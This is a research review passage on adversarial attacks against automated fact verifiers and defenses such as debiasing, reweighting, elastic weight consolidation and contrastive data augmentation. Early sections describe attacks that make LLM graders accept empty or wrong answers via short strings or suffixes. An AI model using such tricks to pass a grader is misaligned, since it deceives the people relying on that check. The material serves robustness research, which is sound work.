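As of December 2026, no one seems to have published results for universal triggers against an LLM verifier. The closest work is softlab-unimore's *FactFlip*, a code repository for testing a RoBERTa verifier and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a downloadable language model. FactFlip needs neither gradients nor training data. It ranks words from a list of antonym pairs by their effect on the model's raw output scores, then uses a language model to work them into claims and check that the claims keep their meaning. The repository explains how to measure attack success rates but doesn't report any.

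A list of antonyms seems a risky source of triggers because many words with a clear opposite can change a claim's meaning. The results will depend heavily on how strict the check is.

Results on tasks other than claim verification suggest that the original method has little effect on newer models. *Endogenous Preferences as Vulnerability Signals* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested it on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using nine benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and common sense. With the triggers added, scores rose by an average of 0.4 points.

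Their own method lowered scores by an average of 40.2 points. It looks for a phrase that makes the model less likely to begin its answer as it normally would. The attacker selects one phrase of up to 32 tokens for each model and adds it unchanged to the end of every prompt. Language models can therefore have universal weaknesses even if Wallace's search doesn't find them. But a phrase that long might work as an instruction, which is a different problem from a misleading word inside a claim.

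Attackers no longer need gradients either. In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) attacked a commercial model that answers fixed questions about a text. Using only the model's output probabilities, they found suffixes that reversed its answers on 43% of unseen documents.

Language models that grade answers offer a closer comparison, because they check a response against a reference much as a verifier checks a claim against evidence. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) replaced the whole response with an empty phrase such as "Thought process:". On questions from several academic subjects, Llama-3-70B accepted this phrase as a correct answer 73.0% of the time and GPT-4o 28.9%. The rate was 3.4% for OpenAI's o1 and 0.5% for Claude 4. Accepting the phrase is clearly an error, since it contains no answer, but an attacker who replaced a whole claim this way would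 have no claim left to spread.

Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, tested both replacing the answer with a string and adding a string to the end of a wrong answer. They built large pools of short, ordinary-looking strings and counted an attack as successful if any string in the pool made the model accept a wrong answer. With replacement, the success rate was above 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of model and dataset, although the median for a single string was only 30.3%. With addition, the average rate was 58.1% for one specialised grading model, 27.5% for a small Llama model and no more than 23% for the Qwen and Gemma models. The results for addition are the better guide to claim verification, because the attacker has to leave the claim in place.

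## Claims that need several facts at once

Besides changing a claim's wording with trigger words or paraphrases, an attacker can write a claim that takes more than one sentence of evidence to support or refute. About 83% of the supported and refuted claims in FEVER's development set need only one piece of evidence. The CUNLP team had reason to expect systems to struggle with the rest. Hidey and colleagues report that the 2018 system two of them built found all the evidence for 86% of claims that needed one sentence, 17% of those that needed two, and 3% of those that needed three or more.

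For FEVER 2.0, the CUNLP team produced about 1,000 claims of seven kinds. TMLab's generated claims also combined facts from two pages, but CUNLP chose which facts to combine and how.

### CUNLP's seven attacks

The simplest attack is the conjunction, in which a program joins two FEVER claims about the same subject with a word such as "and". The new claim is SUPPORTED if both parts are, REFUTED if at least one part is, and NOT ENOUGH INFO otherwise. "Janet Leigh was from New York and was an author" is NOT ENOUGH INFO, because Leigh's page describes her as an author but doesn't mention New York.

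For multi-hop claims, the team added a clause that a system can check only by reading a second page. They took the claim that *The Nice Guys* is a 2016 action comedy and added that its director is "a Danish screenwriter known for the film Lethal Weapon". The system has to find the director, Shane Black, on the film's page and then check Black's page. The claim is correct except for the nationality.

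The third attack adds a detail for which FEVER has no evidence. Adding "born in Seattle" to the claim "Duff McKagan is an American citizen" changes its label to NOT ENOUGH INFO. McKagan was born in Seattle, but FEVER's copy of Wikipedia contains only the introductions of articles. A system that searched the web could find the birthplace, answer SUPPORTED and be marked wrong.

Date changes turn "in 2001" into "4 years before 2005", "before 2008" or "in the first decade of the 21st century". Only the first means the same as the original. If the event took place in 2006, the claim that it happened in 2001 is false, but the claim that it happened before 2008 is true.

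The team wrote the multi-hop temporal claims by hand. One is that the Indiana Territory's first governor "lived long enough to see" statehood. The claim is true, because Indiana became a state in 1816 and the governor, William Henry Harrison, died in 1841. To verify the claim, a system must identify Harrison, find both dates and understand what the quoted phrase implies.

The last two attacks use ambiguous names and word substitutions instead of adding facts. For example, "Kate Hudson is a left wing political activist" is labeled SUPPORTED because a British activist has that name, though a careful reader could fairly take the claim to be about the actress. The substitutions replace words with related ones, such as "filming" with "shooting". A genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the most damaging changes, picked the words that misled a model given gold evidence, and the team removed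 faulty results by hand.

### SubsetNum

Kim and Allan built their SubsetNum template on a transitive rule. If region A is part of region B, and B is smaller than C, then A is smaller than C. One claim is "The area of Nerva, Spain is larger than the area of Madhya Pradesh." Nerva is a town in the province of Huelva, which covers 10,148 km², and Madhya Pradesh covers 308,252 km², so the claim is false. A system needs the pages for Nerva, Huelva and Madhya Pradesh, but Huelva does not appear in the claim.

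They tried a version in the contest's sandbox that compared the populations of Indonesia and the Iraqi town of Abu Al-Khaseeb. Three of seven systems gave the right verdict, but none of the three gave the right evidence. A person wouldn't need Iraq's population to judge that claim either, since general knowledge is enough to rank a town below one of the world's most populous countries. A correct verdict without the listed evidence therefore isn't necessarily a guess.

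(Their paper gives SubsetNum a correctness rate of 0.40, but the counts beside it, 36 acceptable claims out of 47, make it 77%. The rates in that table seem to be in the wrong rows.)

### Missing evidence or wrong inference

Thorne and colleagues published the average results of the eight contest systems for each attack, leaving out claims that failed their check. The last column is the difference between the two scores, which is the share of claims the systems labeled correctly without complete evidence.

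| Attack | Valid claims | FEVER score | Label accuracy | Right label, incomplete evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | 130 | 31.54% | 51.64% | 20.10% |
| Multi-hop temporal | 24 | 8.33% | 24.48% | 16.15% |
| Date changes | 94 | 27.53% | 34.18% | 6.65% |
| Conjunction | 50 | 38.25% | 42.50% | 4.25% |
| Word replacement | 71 | 28.87% | 29.08% | 0.21% |
| SubsetNum | 38 | 0% | 16.12% | 16.12% |

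The gap is wide for multi-hop claims and SubsetNum, where a system must find a page that the claim doesn't name, and narrow for conjunctions and date changes, where it doesn't have to. This suggests that systems fail mainly at retrieval on the first group and mainly at the verdict step on the second. But the gap can undercount retrieval failures, because it misses those that also lead to a wrong label. It also leaves out NOT ENOUGH INFO claims, which need no evidence.

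NOT ENOUGH INFO claims inflate the multi-hop score. According to Hidey and colleagues, the systems failed on 88% of the SUPPORTED multi-hop claims, 93% of the REFUTED ones and 50% of the NOT ENOUGH INFO ones. Given the number of claims with each label, nearly three quarters of the systems' successes were on NOT ENOUGH INFO claims. The systems earned full credit on only about one in ten of the multi-hop claims that needed evidence.

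The SubsetNum results can't establish that systems are poor at combining knowledge, although Thorne and colleagues take both these results and the multi-hop claims as signs of it. All SubsetNum claims were SUPPORTED or REFUTED, so an accuracy of 16% suggests that the systems mostly answered NOT ENOUGH INFO, as Kim and Allan had predicted. That is the right answer for a verifier that never received Huelva's page, whether or not it could have applied the transitive rule.

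CUNLP measured how often its system found the evidence, which separates the two faults more directly. Each cell below gives the figure for its contest entry, then the figure for the repaired system, both on the released half of the claims.

| Attack | All evidence found | Label accuracy | FEVER score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 92.0% → 92.0% | 17.0% → 40.7% | 17.0% → 40.7% |
| Date changes | 79.6% → 79.6% | 31.0% → 53.5% | 27.5% → 42.3% |
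| Multi-hop | 29.1% → 45.4% | 55.8% → 33.7% | 19.8% → 17.4% |
| Multi-hop temporal | 10.3% → 13.8% | 3.3% → 3.3% | 0% → 0% |
| Added unverifiable detail | not applicable | 48.0% → 80.0% | 48.0% → 80.0% |
| Ambiguous names | 62.5% → 79.2% | 70.8% → 79.2% | 58.3% → 70.8% |
| Word replacement | 65.7% → 75.7% | 33.3% → 29.8% | 25.0% → 26.2% |

The original system got five in six conjunction claims wrong, even though it nearly always had the evidence for them. It usually lacked the evidence for multi-hop claims.

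### What the repairs fixed

The contest entry already picked evidence sentences with a pointer network, which chooses items from a list one at a time and takes earlier choices into account. It then gave a single verdict based on all the sentences. In the first of its two main changes, CUNLP added another pointer network, which ranks candidate pages by title and keeps five, and had the sentence network predict a verdict after each of the five sentences it picks.

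A sentence saying that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii isn't enough to refute the claim "Michelle Obama's husband was born in Kenya", so the model should first predict NOT ENOUGH INFO. Once it also has a sentence identifying him as her husband, it should switch to REFUTED. The final verdict comes from averaging the probabilities from these steps.

The second change was a set of rules for dates. A program extracts the dates from the claim and the best evidence sentence and compares them. For the claim that Latvia was a Soviet republic three years after 2009, the program calculates 2012, compares it with the Soviet Union's end in 1991 and returns REFUTED.

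Together, the changes raised the FEVER score on the released claims from 36.20% to 43.36%. Removing the date rules lowered the score by 1.45 points, and also removing the page ranking lowered it by another 2.05. The remaining 3.66 points are the difference between the new and old methods of choosing sentences and verdicts.

The date rules clearly worked on the claims they were written for. The large gains on conjunctions and added details are harder to attribute to better reasoning. The correct label was never SUPPORTED for the conjunctions and always NOT ENOUGH INFO for claims with an added detail, so a system would improve on both just by answering SUPPORTED less often.

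On multi-hop claims, the repaired system was better than the old one at finding evidence but worse at judging the claims. The reported percentages are consistent with a group of 86 claims that all needed evidence. The old system found all the necessary evidence for 25 of them and judged 17 of those correctly. The repaired system found it all for 39 but judged only 15 of those correctly. Hidey and colleagues suspect that the model learned a bias in the claims or labels instead of the relation between claim and evidence. Averaging may also have contributed, since the model learns to answer NOT ENOUGH INFO until it receives the last necessary sentence.

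The repaired system still could not verify multi-hop temporal claims. One such claim was that the most valuable player of the 1976 Canada Cup was born before the tournament first took place. The system found the pages for both Bobby Orr and the tournament, but it could not determine that Orr's birth year, 1948, comes before 1976. The rules apply only when the claim itself contains a date.

### Search over two, three and four pages

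CUNLP's multi-hop claims were too few to train on. Jiang, Bordia and colleagues (2020) built *HoVer*, a dataset of about 26,000 claims that need evidence from two to four Wikipedia articles. They started from question-and-answer pairs that draw on two pages, had people turn them into claims, and then replaced names with descriptions from additional pages. In one claim about the Ford Fusion, they replaced the name of the driver Patrick Carpentier with "The Rookie of The Year in the 1997 CART season". A further edit replaced the car's name with a description of it as the model that another driver, Trevor Bayne, drives.

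Each replacement removes a search term. A word-matching retriever that returned 100 pages found all the necessary ones for 80% of two-page claims, 39% of three-page claims and 16% of four-page claims. A BERT verifier that was trained on such claims and given the gold evidence classified 79.8%, 83.5% and 78.6% correctly, respectively, so it was about as accurate with four pages as with two.

The whole system labeled 73.7% of claims correctly, but only 14.5% of its answers combined the right label with evidence from every necessary page, so most of its correct labels came without full evidence. People reached 88% and 81% on these two measures on a sample of 100 claims. A model that saw only the claim reached 63.7% label accuracy, so some of the system's correct labels probably came from the claims' wording.

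To find a page that the claim doesn't name, a system has to search again using what the first search returned. *Natural Logic-guided Autoregressive Multi-hop Document Retrieval for Fact Verification* (Aly and Vlachos, 2022) gives the example of a claim that an Iraqi comedian born in 1973 hosted the 66th Primetime Emmy Awards. Searching for the claim's words leads to pages about Iraqi comedians. The system needs to search for Seth Meyers, whom the awards page names as the host.

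The AdMIRaL retriever chooses each new page based on the sentences it has already retrieved. To determine when to stop, it matches each part of the claim to a part of the evidence and labels the relation between them. It continues searching if any part of the claim, such as "by an Iraqi comedian", has no related evidence.

On CUNLP's adversarial claims, the share of necessary pages among the top five results rose from 77% to 86%, and from 54% to 74% for claims that needed two pages. Aly and Vlachos measured only retrieval on these claims, so the gain doesn't show whether verdicts improved. They also acknowledge that their logic is unsuited to numbers and time ranges, so AdMIRaL helps little with the inference that CUNLP's temporal claims require.

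### Splitting the claim into parts

Language models made it practical to check a claim another way, by breaking it into simple questions and combining the answers. In ProgramFC, an influential version, a model writes a short program for each claim. *CECOR* (2026) describes the program's steps as looking up a fact, checking a statement or combining earlier results. For the Emmy claim, a program might look up who hosted the ceremony, check whether that person is Iraqi, check the year of birth, and require both checks to succeed.

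*ReflectFact* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared several such methods, all using GPT-4o-mini and gold evidence. The scores are macro-F1. EX-FEVER is another multi-hop dataset.

| Method | HoVer, 2 pages | HoVer, 3 pages | HoVer, 4 pages | EX-FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 76.72% | 73.10% | 68.89% | 74.45% |
| HiSS, judges each part | 75.45% | 65.10% | 66.02% | 78.61% |
| BiDeV, resolves vague references first | 80.08% | 74.57% | 69.95% | 79.66% |
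| ReflectFact, checks each step | 83.33% | 76.91% | 73.74% | 83.76% |

Splitting the claim helped on EX-FEVER, but on HoVer, HiSS did worse than simply asking for a verdict. One reason is that splitting can remove the false part of a claim. Zhao and colleagues describe a system that replaced "a 2017 American black comedy crime film" with the title *War Dogs*. The film came out in 2016, so the replacement removed the error the system was supposed to find. The same step would turn CUNLP's "Danish screenwriter" into Shane Black and make the claim true. ReflectFact therefore has the model review each step in light of the whole task. Without that review, its score on four-page claims falls from 73.74% to 69.98%.

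Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Multi-Hop Reasoning in Structural Causal Models via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, also report mixed results. ProgramFC raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on four-page HoVer claims from 48.28% to 59.45%, but it scored only 52.60% with GPT-3.5, which reached 59.57% when giving a verdict directly. They also found that accuracy rose as reasoning chains got longer, up to a point, and then fell. A model they trained to keep its chains short and tied to evidence reached 60.88%, barely above GPT-3.5's direct verdicts.

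Decomposition seems to help when a model would otherwise overlook part of a claim, and to hurt when the extra steps introduce more errors than they prevent. All these results come from small or older models, which make more errors per step.

### Training on synthetic multi-hop claims

Another possible reason verifiers fail on these claims is that their training data contains few of them. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Verifying the Verifiers* with automatically generated examples. A language model extracts a fact from a Wikipedia page, generates a question about it and answers the question from another page. For example, the fact that computers execute programs leads to the question of what a program is. After several rounds, the model combines the facts into one statement. It makes unsupported statements by removing some of the documents or changing a detail.

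An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 57,000 ordinary inference examples achieved a macro-F1 of 75.6% on HoVer and 58.5% on CoverBench, a collection of complex claims that includes tables and financial data. Adding 25,200 synthetic examples to the training data raised these scores to 81.0% and 66.0%. On two groups of simpler claims, the gains were one point or less.

The gains were concentrated on complex claims, which is good evidence that training data was part of the problem. The second model also had 44% more examples, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the type of training data from the amount. A third model with 25,200 extra single-fact examples would have settled this. The models were also given the documents, so the result applies only to the verdict step.

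OpenAI's o1, with nine worked examples in the prompt and no special training, scored 85.3% on the same HoVer claims. Since o1 dates from 2024, the best models of 2026 are unlikely to have serious trouble combining facts from a few supplied pages. They may still have trouble finding the pages, which is why later attacks on systems that search the web use indirect references.

### Harder questions or attacks?

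Arguably, none of this is an attack, because a claim that needs four facts is harder than a claim that needs one, and a system that fails on it has only reached the limit of its ability. Aly and Vlachos's experiment provides evidence for this view. The initial search found 54% of the pages for CUNLP's two-page claims but only 36% for FEVER's own two-page claims, so the adversarial claims were easier by this measure. CUNLP's success seems to owe much to submitting many claims of a kind that is rare in FEVER.

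The objection matters less for security, because people do make claims that take several facts to check, such as "Lesotho is the smallest country in Africa", and anyone can hide a falsehood in a subordinate clause. But it matters a great deal for explaining the failures. A verifier that changes its verdict after a harmless rewording has a problem with how it processes language, whereas ordinary errors may be enough to explain why it fails on a longer chain of facts. If a verifier judges 90% of single facts correctly and its errors are independent, it will get all four parts of a four-fact claim right only 66% of the time ($0.9^4$).

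A fair test of composition would therefore start with parts that the verifier can judge separately:

$$\text{Composition failure rate} = \frac{\text{claims with every part judged correctly but the whole judged wrongly}}{\text{claims with every part judged correctly}}$$

Hidey and colleagues built their conjunctions from existing FEVER claims, so they could have calculated this, but they report results only for the whole claims. Rewriting a date as "4 years before 2005" comes closest to a fair attack as it stands, because the claim keeps its meaning, evidence and label, but the published score combines these rewrites with date changes that alter the meaning.

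The experimenter should also run the test with gold evidence, accept any sufficient set of evidence when testing retrieval, and balance the labels within each attack. For example, 46 of CUNLP's 55 multi-hop temporal claims were SUPPORTED, so a program that always answered SUPPORTED would have had a label accuracy of 84%, far above any real system's average.

Clear labels are the hardest condition to meet. Jiang and colleagues discuss the claim "Christian Bale starred in a 2010 movie directed by an American director", with evidence about a film by an English director. The evidence contradicts a detail but doesn't refute the claim, because Bale could also have starred in an American director's film that year. When Jiang and colleagues had a new annotator label 100 HoVer claims, only 63% of the labels matched the originals. Merging REFUTED and NOT ENOUGH INFO into one class raised agreement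 to 90%.

FEVER separates refuted claims from claims with too little evidence to decide, which makes claims like the one about the Danish screenwriter hard to label. A sentence calling Shane Black American seems to refute that claim, but he could be both American and Danish. FEVER leaves "Shakira is Canadian" undecided for the same reason.

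## Whether training against attacks made verifiers robust

CUNLP repaired its contest system by adding components for particular kinds of claims, such as rules for dates. Other researchers tried a more general remedy by changing how the verifier learns. Some used debiasing, which makes a model rely less on known shortcuts. Others used adversarial training, which adds adversarial or contrasting examples to the training data.

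A verifier trained to handle one attack may still fail on others, and it may become less accurate on ordinary claims. Most of the papers below measure success on the Symmetric set, where every claim appears with both supporting and refuting evidence, and fewer test anything else.

### Giving some claims more weight

Schuster and colleagues, who had found FEVER's give-away phrases, tried to cancel them out by giving some training claims more weight than others. Suppose 100 claims contain "did not", of which 80 are labelled REFUTED and the other two labels have 10 each. Counting each of those 20 claims eight times makes the three labels equally common, so the phrase no longer predicts the label.

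Most claims contain several phrases, so an algorithm has to choose all the weights together. It gives each claim $i$ an extra weight $\alpha^{(i)}$. Among the claims containing phrase $w_j$, the weighted share with label $c$ is then

$$b_j^c = \frac{\sum_{i:\,w_j \in i,\; y^{(i)}=c}\left(1+\alpha^{(i)}\right)}{\sum_{i:\,w_j \in i}\left(1+\alpha^{(i)}\right)}$$

The algorithm looks for the weights that minimise

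$$\sum_j \max_c b_j^c + \lambda\lVert\alpha\rVert_2$$

The first term is small when no label dominates any phrase, and the second keeps the weights from growing too large.

The weights balanced the data as intended. The REFUTED share for "did not" fell from 83% to 35%, and all ten of the strongest phrases ended up between 30% and 35%. But BERT's accuracy on the new Symmetric pairs rose only from 58.3% to 61.6%. Either the phrases caused few of BERT's errors, or BERT was also using subtler cues that the weights didn't correct for.

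### Training next to a claim-only model

Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, used a second model, given only the claim, to find the cues. During training, this bias model's predictions determined how much the main verifier learned from each example. The researchers discarded the bias model afterwards.

Their first method, product of experts, multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

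$$p_C(y) = \frac{p_B(y)\,p_M(y)}{\sum_k p_B(k)\,p_M(k)}$$

Here $p_B$ comes from the bias model and $p_M$ from the main model. The main model trains on the loss of the combination, $-\log p_C(y)$, where $y$ is the correct label.

Suppose there are two labels, and the bias model gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 while the main model gives it 0.6. The combined probability is 0.54/(0.54 + 0.04), or 0.93. The main model's loss would be 0.51 on its own, but the combined loss is 0.07. Training on this example therefore changes the main model little, because the bias model already predicts the label from the claim's wording.

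The second method, debiased focal loss, leaves the main model's prediction alone and shrinks its loss directly:

$$L = -\left(1-p_B(y)\right)^{\gamma}\log p_M(y)$$

The rows below show how the two methods treat the same example when $\gamma = 2$, the value used in the experiments. The main model gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 in every row, so its ordinary loss is 0.51.

| Bias model's probability for the correct label | Combined probability | Loss, product of experts | Loss, debiased focal loss |
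|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (wording gives the answer away) | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 (wording is uninformative) | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 (wording is misleading) | 0.14 | 1.95 | 0.41 |

Product of experts also raises the loss on claims with misleading wording, such as a true claim containing "did not". Debiased focal loss can only lower the loss on a claim, so it works by giving the other claims less weight.

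Product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on the Symmetric pairs from 56.49% to 66.25%, and debiased focal loss raised it to 64.02%. The first result is impressive because the main model was trained without any examples like those in the test.

Both methods require the researchers to know which shortcut to look for. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) tries to avoid this by using TinyBERT, a small, weak version of BERT, as the bias model and letting it see the evidence too. Symmetric accuracy rose by less than five points, from 55.13% to 59.95%, and accuracy on ordinary claims fell by 3.6 points. Knowing the shortcut in advance seems to help a lot.

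### Subtracting the claim-only verdict

In *Counterfactual Debiasing for Fact Verification*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) apply their correction after training. Their method, CLEVER, trains an ordinary verifier and a claim-only model separately. For each new claim, it subtracts the claim-only model's probabilities from the verifier's and picks the label with the highest result.

In one of the CLEVER examples, the claim and its evidence list the same US states as allowing electrocution, except that one has Idaho where the other has Virginia. The correct verdict is REFUTED. The verifier gives SUPPORTED a probability of 0.89, but the claim-only model gives it 0.98. Subtracting the claim-only model's probabilities from the verifier's leaves −0.09 for SUPPORTED and +0.09 for REFUTED, so CLEVER answers REFUTED. In effect, CLEVER measures whether the evidence makes the claim look more or less likely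 to be true than its wording alone does.

This can also ruin a correct verdict. If the claim is true, the verifier gives SUPPORTED 0.95 and the claim-only model gives it 0.98, CLEVER answers REFUTED even though both models were right. A coefficient $\alpha$ can soften the subtraction, but the problem remains. With two labels, CLEVER is right only if

$$2p - 1 > \alpha\,(2q - 1)$$

where $p$ is the verifier's probability for the correct label and $q$ is the claim-only model's. When the claim-only model is wrong, $q$ is below 0.5 and the right-hand side is negative, so subtraction can correct verdicts but never spoil them. When the claim-only model is right, subtraction can only spoil them.

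One of Xu and colleagues' main tests, called Hard, consists entirely of FEVER claims that a claim-only model gets wrong. If that model makes the same mistakes as the claim-only model inside CLEVER, their method, then CLEVER cannot lower the score on this set. The rise from 78.05% to 90.17% is therefore weak evidence. Their tests on multi-hop claims and on real claims from websites select examples in the same way.

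Hard contains 3,317 of the 16,664 supported and refuted claims in the development set. On the other 80%, subtraction can only lower accuracy. Xu and colleagues report no accuracy for ordinary FEVER claims, so readers cannot tell how much accuracy the method loses on them.

The rise on the Symmetric pairs, from 72.08% to 84.73%, is better evidence. However, that test also suits the method, because a claim's wording alone doesn't help predict the correct label there.

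### Fine-tuning and forgetting

Another approach is to fine-tune a trained verifier on a small number of adversarial examples. Thorne and Vlachos did this with about 700 Symmetric examples, less than 1% of the size of FEVER. BERT's accuracy on other Symmetric examples rose from 74.77% to 87.07%, but its accuracy on ordinary FEVER claims fell from 86.88% to 78.82%.

Researchers call such a loss catastrophic forgetting. Training on the new examples changes the same parameters that the model needs for its old task, and the new data contains no information about which changes harm its performance on that task. Thorne and Vlachos blame the labels in particular. The 700 Symmetric examples are all labelled SUPPORTED or REFUTED, so training on them teaches the model never to answer NOT ENOUGH INFO.

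They found a more extreme case in natural language inference, where they fine-tuned an ESIM model on sentence pairs that contained antonyms and were all contradictions. The model's accuracy became nearly perfect on such pairs but fell to just above chance on ordinary ones, because it had learned to answer "contradiction" every time. Testing it only on antonym pairs would have made the training look successful.

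To reduce forgetting, Thorne and Vlachos used elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty to $L_{\text{new}}$, the loss on the new examples:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $\theta_i^*$ is the value of parameter $i$ after the original training, and $\theta_i$ is its current value. $F_i$, the Fisher information, estimates how much changing that parameter affects the model's predictions on the original data. The team approximated it by squaring the gradients on a sample of the original examples.

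With $\lambda = 10^7$, the setting that worked best for BERT, moving a parameter by 0.001 adds $5F_i$ to the loss. This is a large penalty of 0.5 if $F_i$ is 0.1, but only 0.005 if $F_i$ is 0.001. Training can therefore change the parameters that matter little for ordinary claims while keeping the important ones almost fixed.

With the penalty, BERT scored 82.23% on ordinary claims and 85.11% on Symmetric ones. The penalty restored 3.4 of the 8.1 points BERT had lost on ordinary claims but erased two of the 12.3 points it had gained on Symmetric ones.

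Thorne and Vlachos also tried mixing the 700 examples into FEVER's training data from the start. They call the gains modest, which is fair for BERT, whose Symmetric accuracy rose to 79.24%. But RoBERTa, the stronger model, rose from 78.34% to 87.03%, and its accuracy on ordinary claims barely changed (88.12% before and 88.11% after). Mixing was arguably the better choice for RoBERTa, since fine-tuning with the penalty brought it to 89.63% on Symmetric but only 85.12% on ordinary claims.

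### Training pairs that differ in one fact

People wrote the Symmetric examples by hand, which is too slow for a large training set. Lee, Won and colleagues (2021), in *CrossAug*, automated the process:

1. A language model turns a supported claim into a false one. For example, it changes "over 30 days" to "less than 10 days" in a claim about how long the filming of *Little Miss Sunshine* took.
2. A program finds the words that changed, looks for the original words in the evidence and makes the same replacement there.
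3. The program pairs both claims with both pieces of evidence, which gives two SUPPORTED and two REFUTED examples.

The program skips the second step if more than three words changed, because longer replacements often produce nonsense. The method added 58 new examples for every 100 in FEVER, and BERT's accuracy on the Symmetric set rose from 58.77% to 68.90%.

Adding only altered evidence to the training data raised accuracy to 67.06%, compared with 61.00% for adding only false claims. This makes sense because a model that sees the same claim with two different verdicts can't predict the verdict from the claim's wording alone.

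Replacing a few words to create contrasting examples works less well when the evidence spans several documents. *EXPLAIN, EDIT, GENERATE* (2023) describes RACE, a method for producing these examples for multi-hop claims. *Causal Walk* (2024) argues that earlier causal debiasing methods deal mainly with shallow patterns, such as negation words, and miss patterns hidden in a chain of evidence.

Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, found naturally occurring pairs of nearly identical evidence in Wikipedia's edit history. For example, when an editor updates the worldwide sales of the Toyota Prius from 4.7 million to 5.264 million, the claim that it sold more than 5 million changes from false to true. Annotators reviewed 304,671 revised sentences, found 107,056 in which a fact had changed, and wrote claims whose verdict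 depended on whether the old or new version was used as evidence.

This produced 325,724 pairs for the VitaminC dataset. The team made another 163,180 by applying the Symmetric method to FEVER claims, so a third of VitaminC has the same design as the Symmetric test.

ALBERT-xlarge, a relative of BERT, changed its verdict on 65% of FEVER claims when the researchers swapped the evidence for contrasting evidence. After training on VitaminC and FEVER together, it changed its verdict on 91%. Another experiment suggests that the improvement was not just due to more data, because accuracy on adversarial tests rose with the share of VitaminC examples in a training set fixed at 100,000.

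### Claims that people wrote to fool people

Eisenschlos, Dhingra and colleagues (2021) collected 12,968 claims for *Fool Me Twice* through a game among Google employees. They complained that FEVER's writers had no reason to make claims plausible, which led to claims such as "Toy Story is incapable of being a film."

A player of the game reads a Wikipedia page, writes a true or false claim about it and marks the evidence. The interface shows what a word-matching retriever would find and highlights the words that help the retriever, so the player can avoid them. Other players then see two claims and must pick the false one. They start with 120 points and lose some as time passes or when they ask for evidence. The points these players lose go to the writer.

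But if the other players choose wrongly, the writer gets nothing. The best strategy is therefore to write a claim that people judge correctly after some effort, which is close to the definition of a valid adversarial claim. Players chose correctly 80% of the time. The researchers inspected the 25 claims that players most often got wrong and removed three faulty ones.

Phrases that give away a claim's label mostly disappeared from the game's training claims. In FEVER, the strongest two-word cues for REFUTED include "is only" and "did not". In the game's claims, they include "the second" and "is a", which have little to do with whether a claim is true. Lee and colleagues used these claims to test verifiers trained on FEVER.

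### Success on the Symmetric set

Each cell in the table gives accuracy before and after treatment, as the original papers report it. The last column gives accuracy on a set usually called Adversarial. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay say their version consists of the supported and refuted claims from FEVER 2.0, with gold evidence.

| Method | Model | Ordinary FEVER claims | Symmetric | Adversarial |
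|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | BERT | 86.2% → 84.6% | 58.3% → 61.6% | not tested |
| Debiased focal loss | BERT | 85.99% → 83.07% | 56.49% → 64.02% | not tested |
| Product of experts | BERT | 85.99% → 86.46% | 56.49% → 66.25% | not tested |
| CLEVER | BERT | not reported | 72.08% → 84.73% | 61.93% → 68.34% |
| Fine-tuning | BERT | 86.88% → 78.82% | 74.77% → 87.07% | not tested |
| Fine-tuning with the penalty | BERT | 86.88% → 82.23% | 74.77% → 85.11% | not tested |
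| CrossAug | BERT | 86.15% → 85.34% | 58.77% → 68.90% | 49.66% → 51.78% |
| VitaminC added to FEVER | ALBERT-xlarge | 96.47% → 96.05% | 87.08% → 94.80% | 72.58% → 80.94% |

Every method helped on the Symmetric set, but their starting points vary too much to rank them. *IBADR* (2023) notes that the set has two versions, which may explain some of the variation.

It doesn't explain why BERT starts at 72.08% in Xu and colleagues' experiment. Their test has 717 pairs, as many as Schuster and colleagues newly wrote in 2019, and its labels are exactly as expected. Their training settings also match Lee and colleagues'. The obvious difference is that they left NOT ENOUGH INFO claims out of the training data.

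That omission seems to have raised BERT's score by 13 points, more than CrossAug did. NOT ENOUGH INFO is never correct on the Symmetric set, so a verifier that can't give this answer avoids those errors. Many of BERT's errors in the earlier experiments were therefore probably NOT ENOUGH INFO answers rather than wrong verdicts caused by "did not".

Some of the reported gains may have the same explanation. CrossAug adds only SUPPORTED and REFUTED examples, which makes NOT ENOUGH INFO rarer in training. When Xu and colleagues reran the older methods without the NOT ENOUGH INFO label, the gains shrank to 6.8 points for CrossAug, 4.4 for product of experts and 1.3 for reweighting.

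### Transfer to other attacks

The evidence for transfer is much weaker. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, CrossAug raised accuracy on the Adversarial set by only 2.1 points. Adding paraphrased claims to the training data raised it by 2.9 points, though it barely improved the Symmetric score. When Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment, CrossAug scored 61.72%, slightly below untreated BERT.

Product of experts also gave inconsistent results, with a gain of 1.4 points in one experiment and 5.3 in the other. CLEVER gained 6.4.

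Lee and colleagues report that, on claims from *Fool Me Twice*, CrossAug raised accuracy from 40.81% to 44.17% and product of experts raised it to 46.69%. They count this as evidence of better generalisation. However, the claims are all either true or false, in nearly equal numbers, so guessing at random between the two would give about 50%, which is higher than any of the methods scored.

VitaminC has the best transfer result, a gain of 8.4 points on the Adversarial set. The gain probably came from its contrasting evidence, because adding the inference dataset MNLI to FEVER instead lowered the score by 2.6 points. Model size had an even larger effect. With FEVER alone, ALBERT-xlarge scored 10.6 points higher than the smaller ALBERT-base.

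Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay also tested models on 186 of Atanasova and colleagues' claims containing trigger words. Adding VitaminC to the training data raised ALBERT-xlarge's accuracy from 32.80% to 65.59%, but a model trained only on MNLI scored 72.58%. The trigger claims seem to exploit patterns that models learn from FEVER, which a model trained only on MNLI would not have learned. The test set is also small, and many of Atanasova and colleagues' generated claims had doubtful labels.

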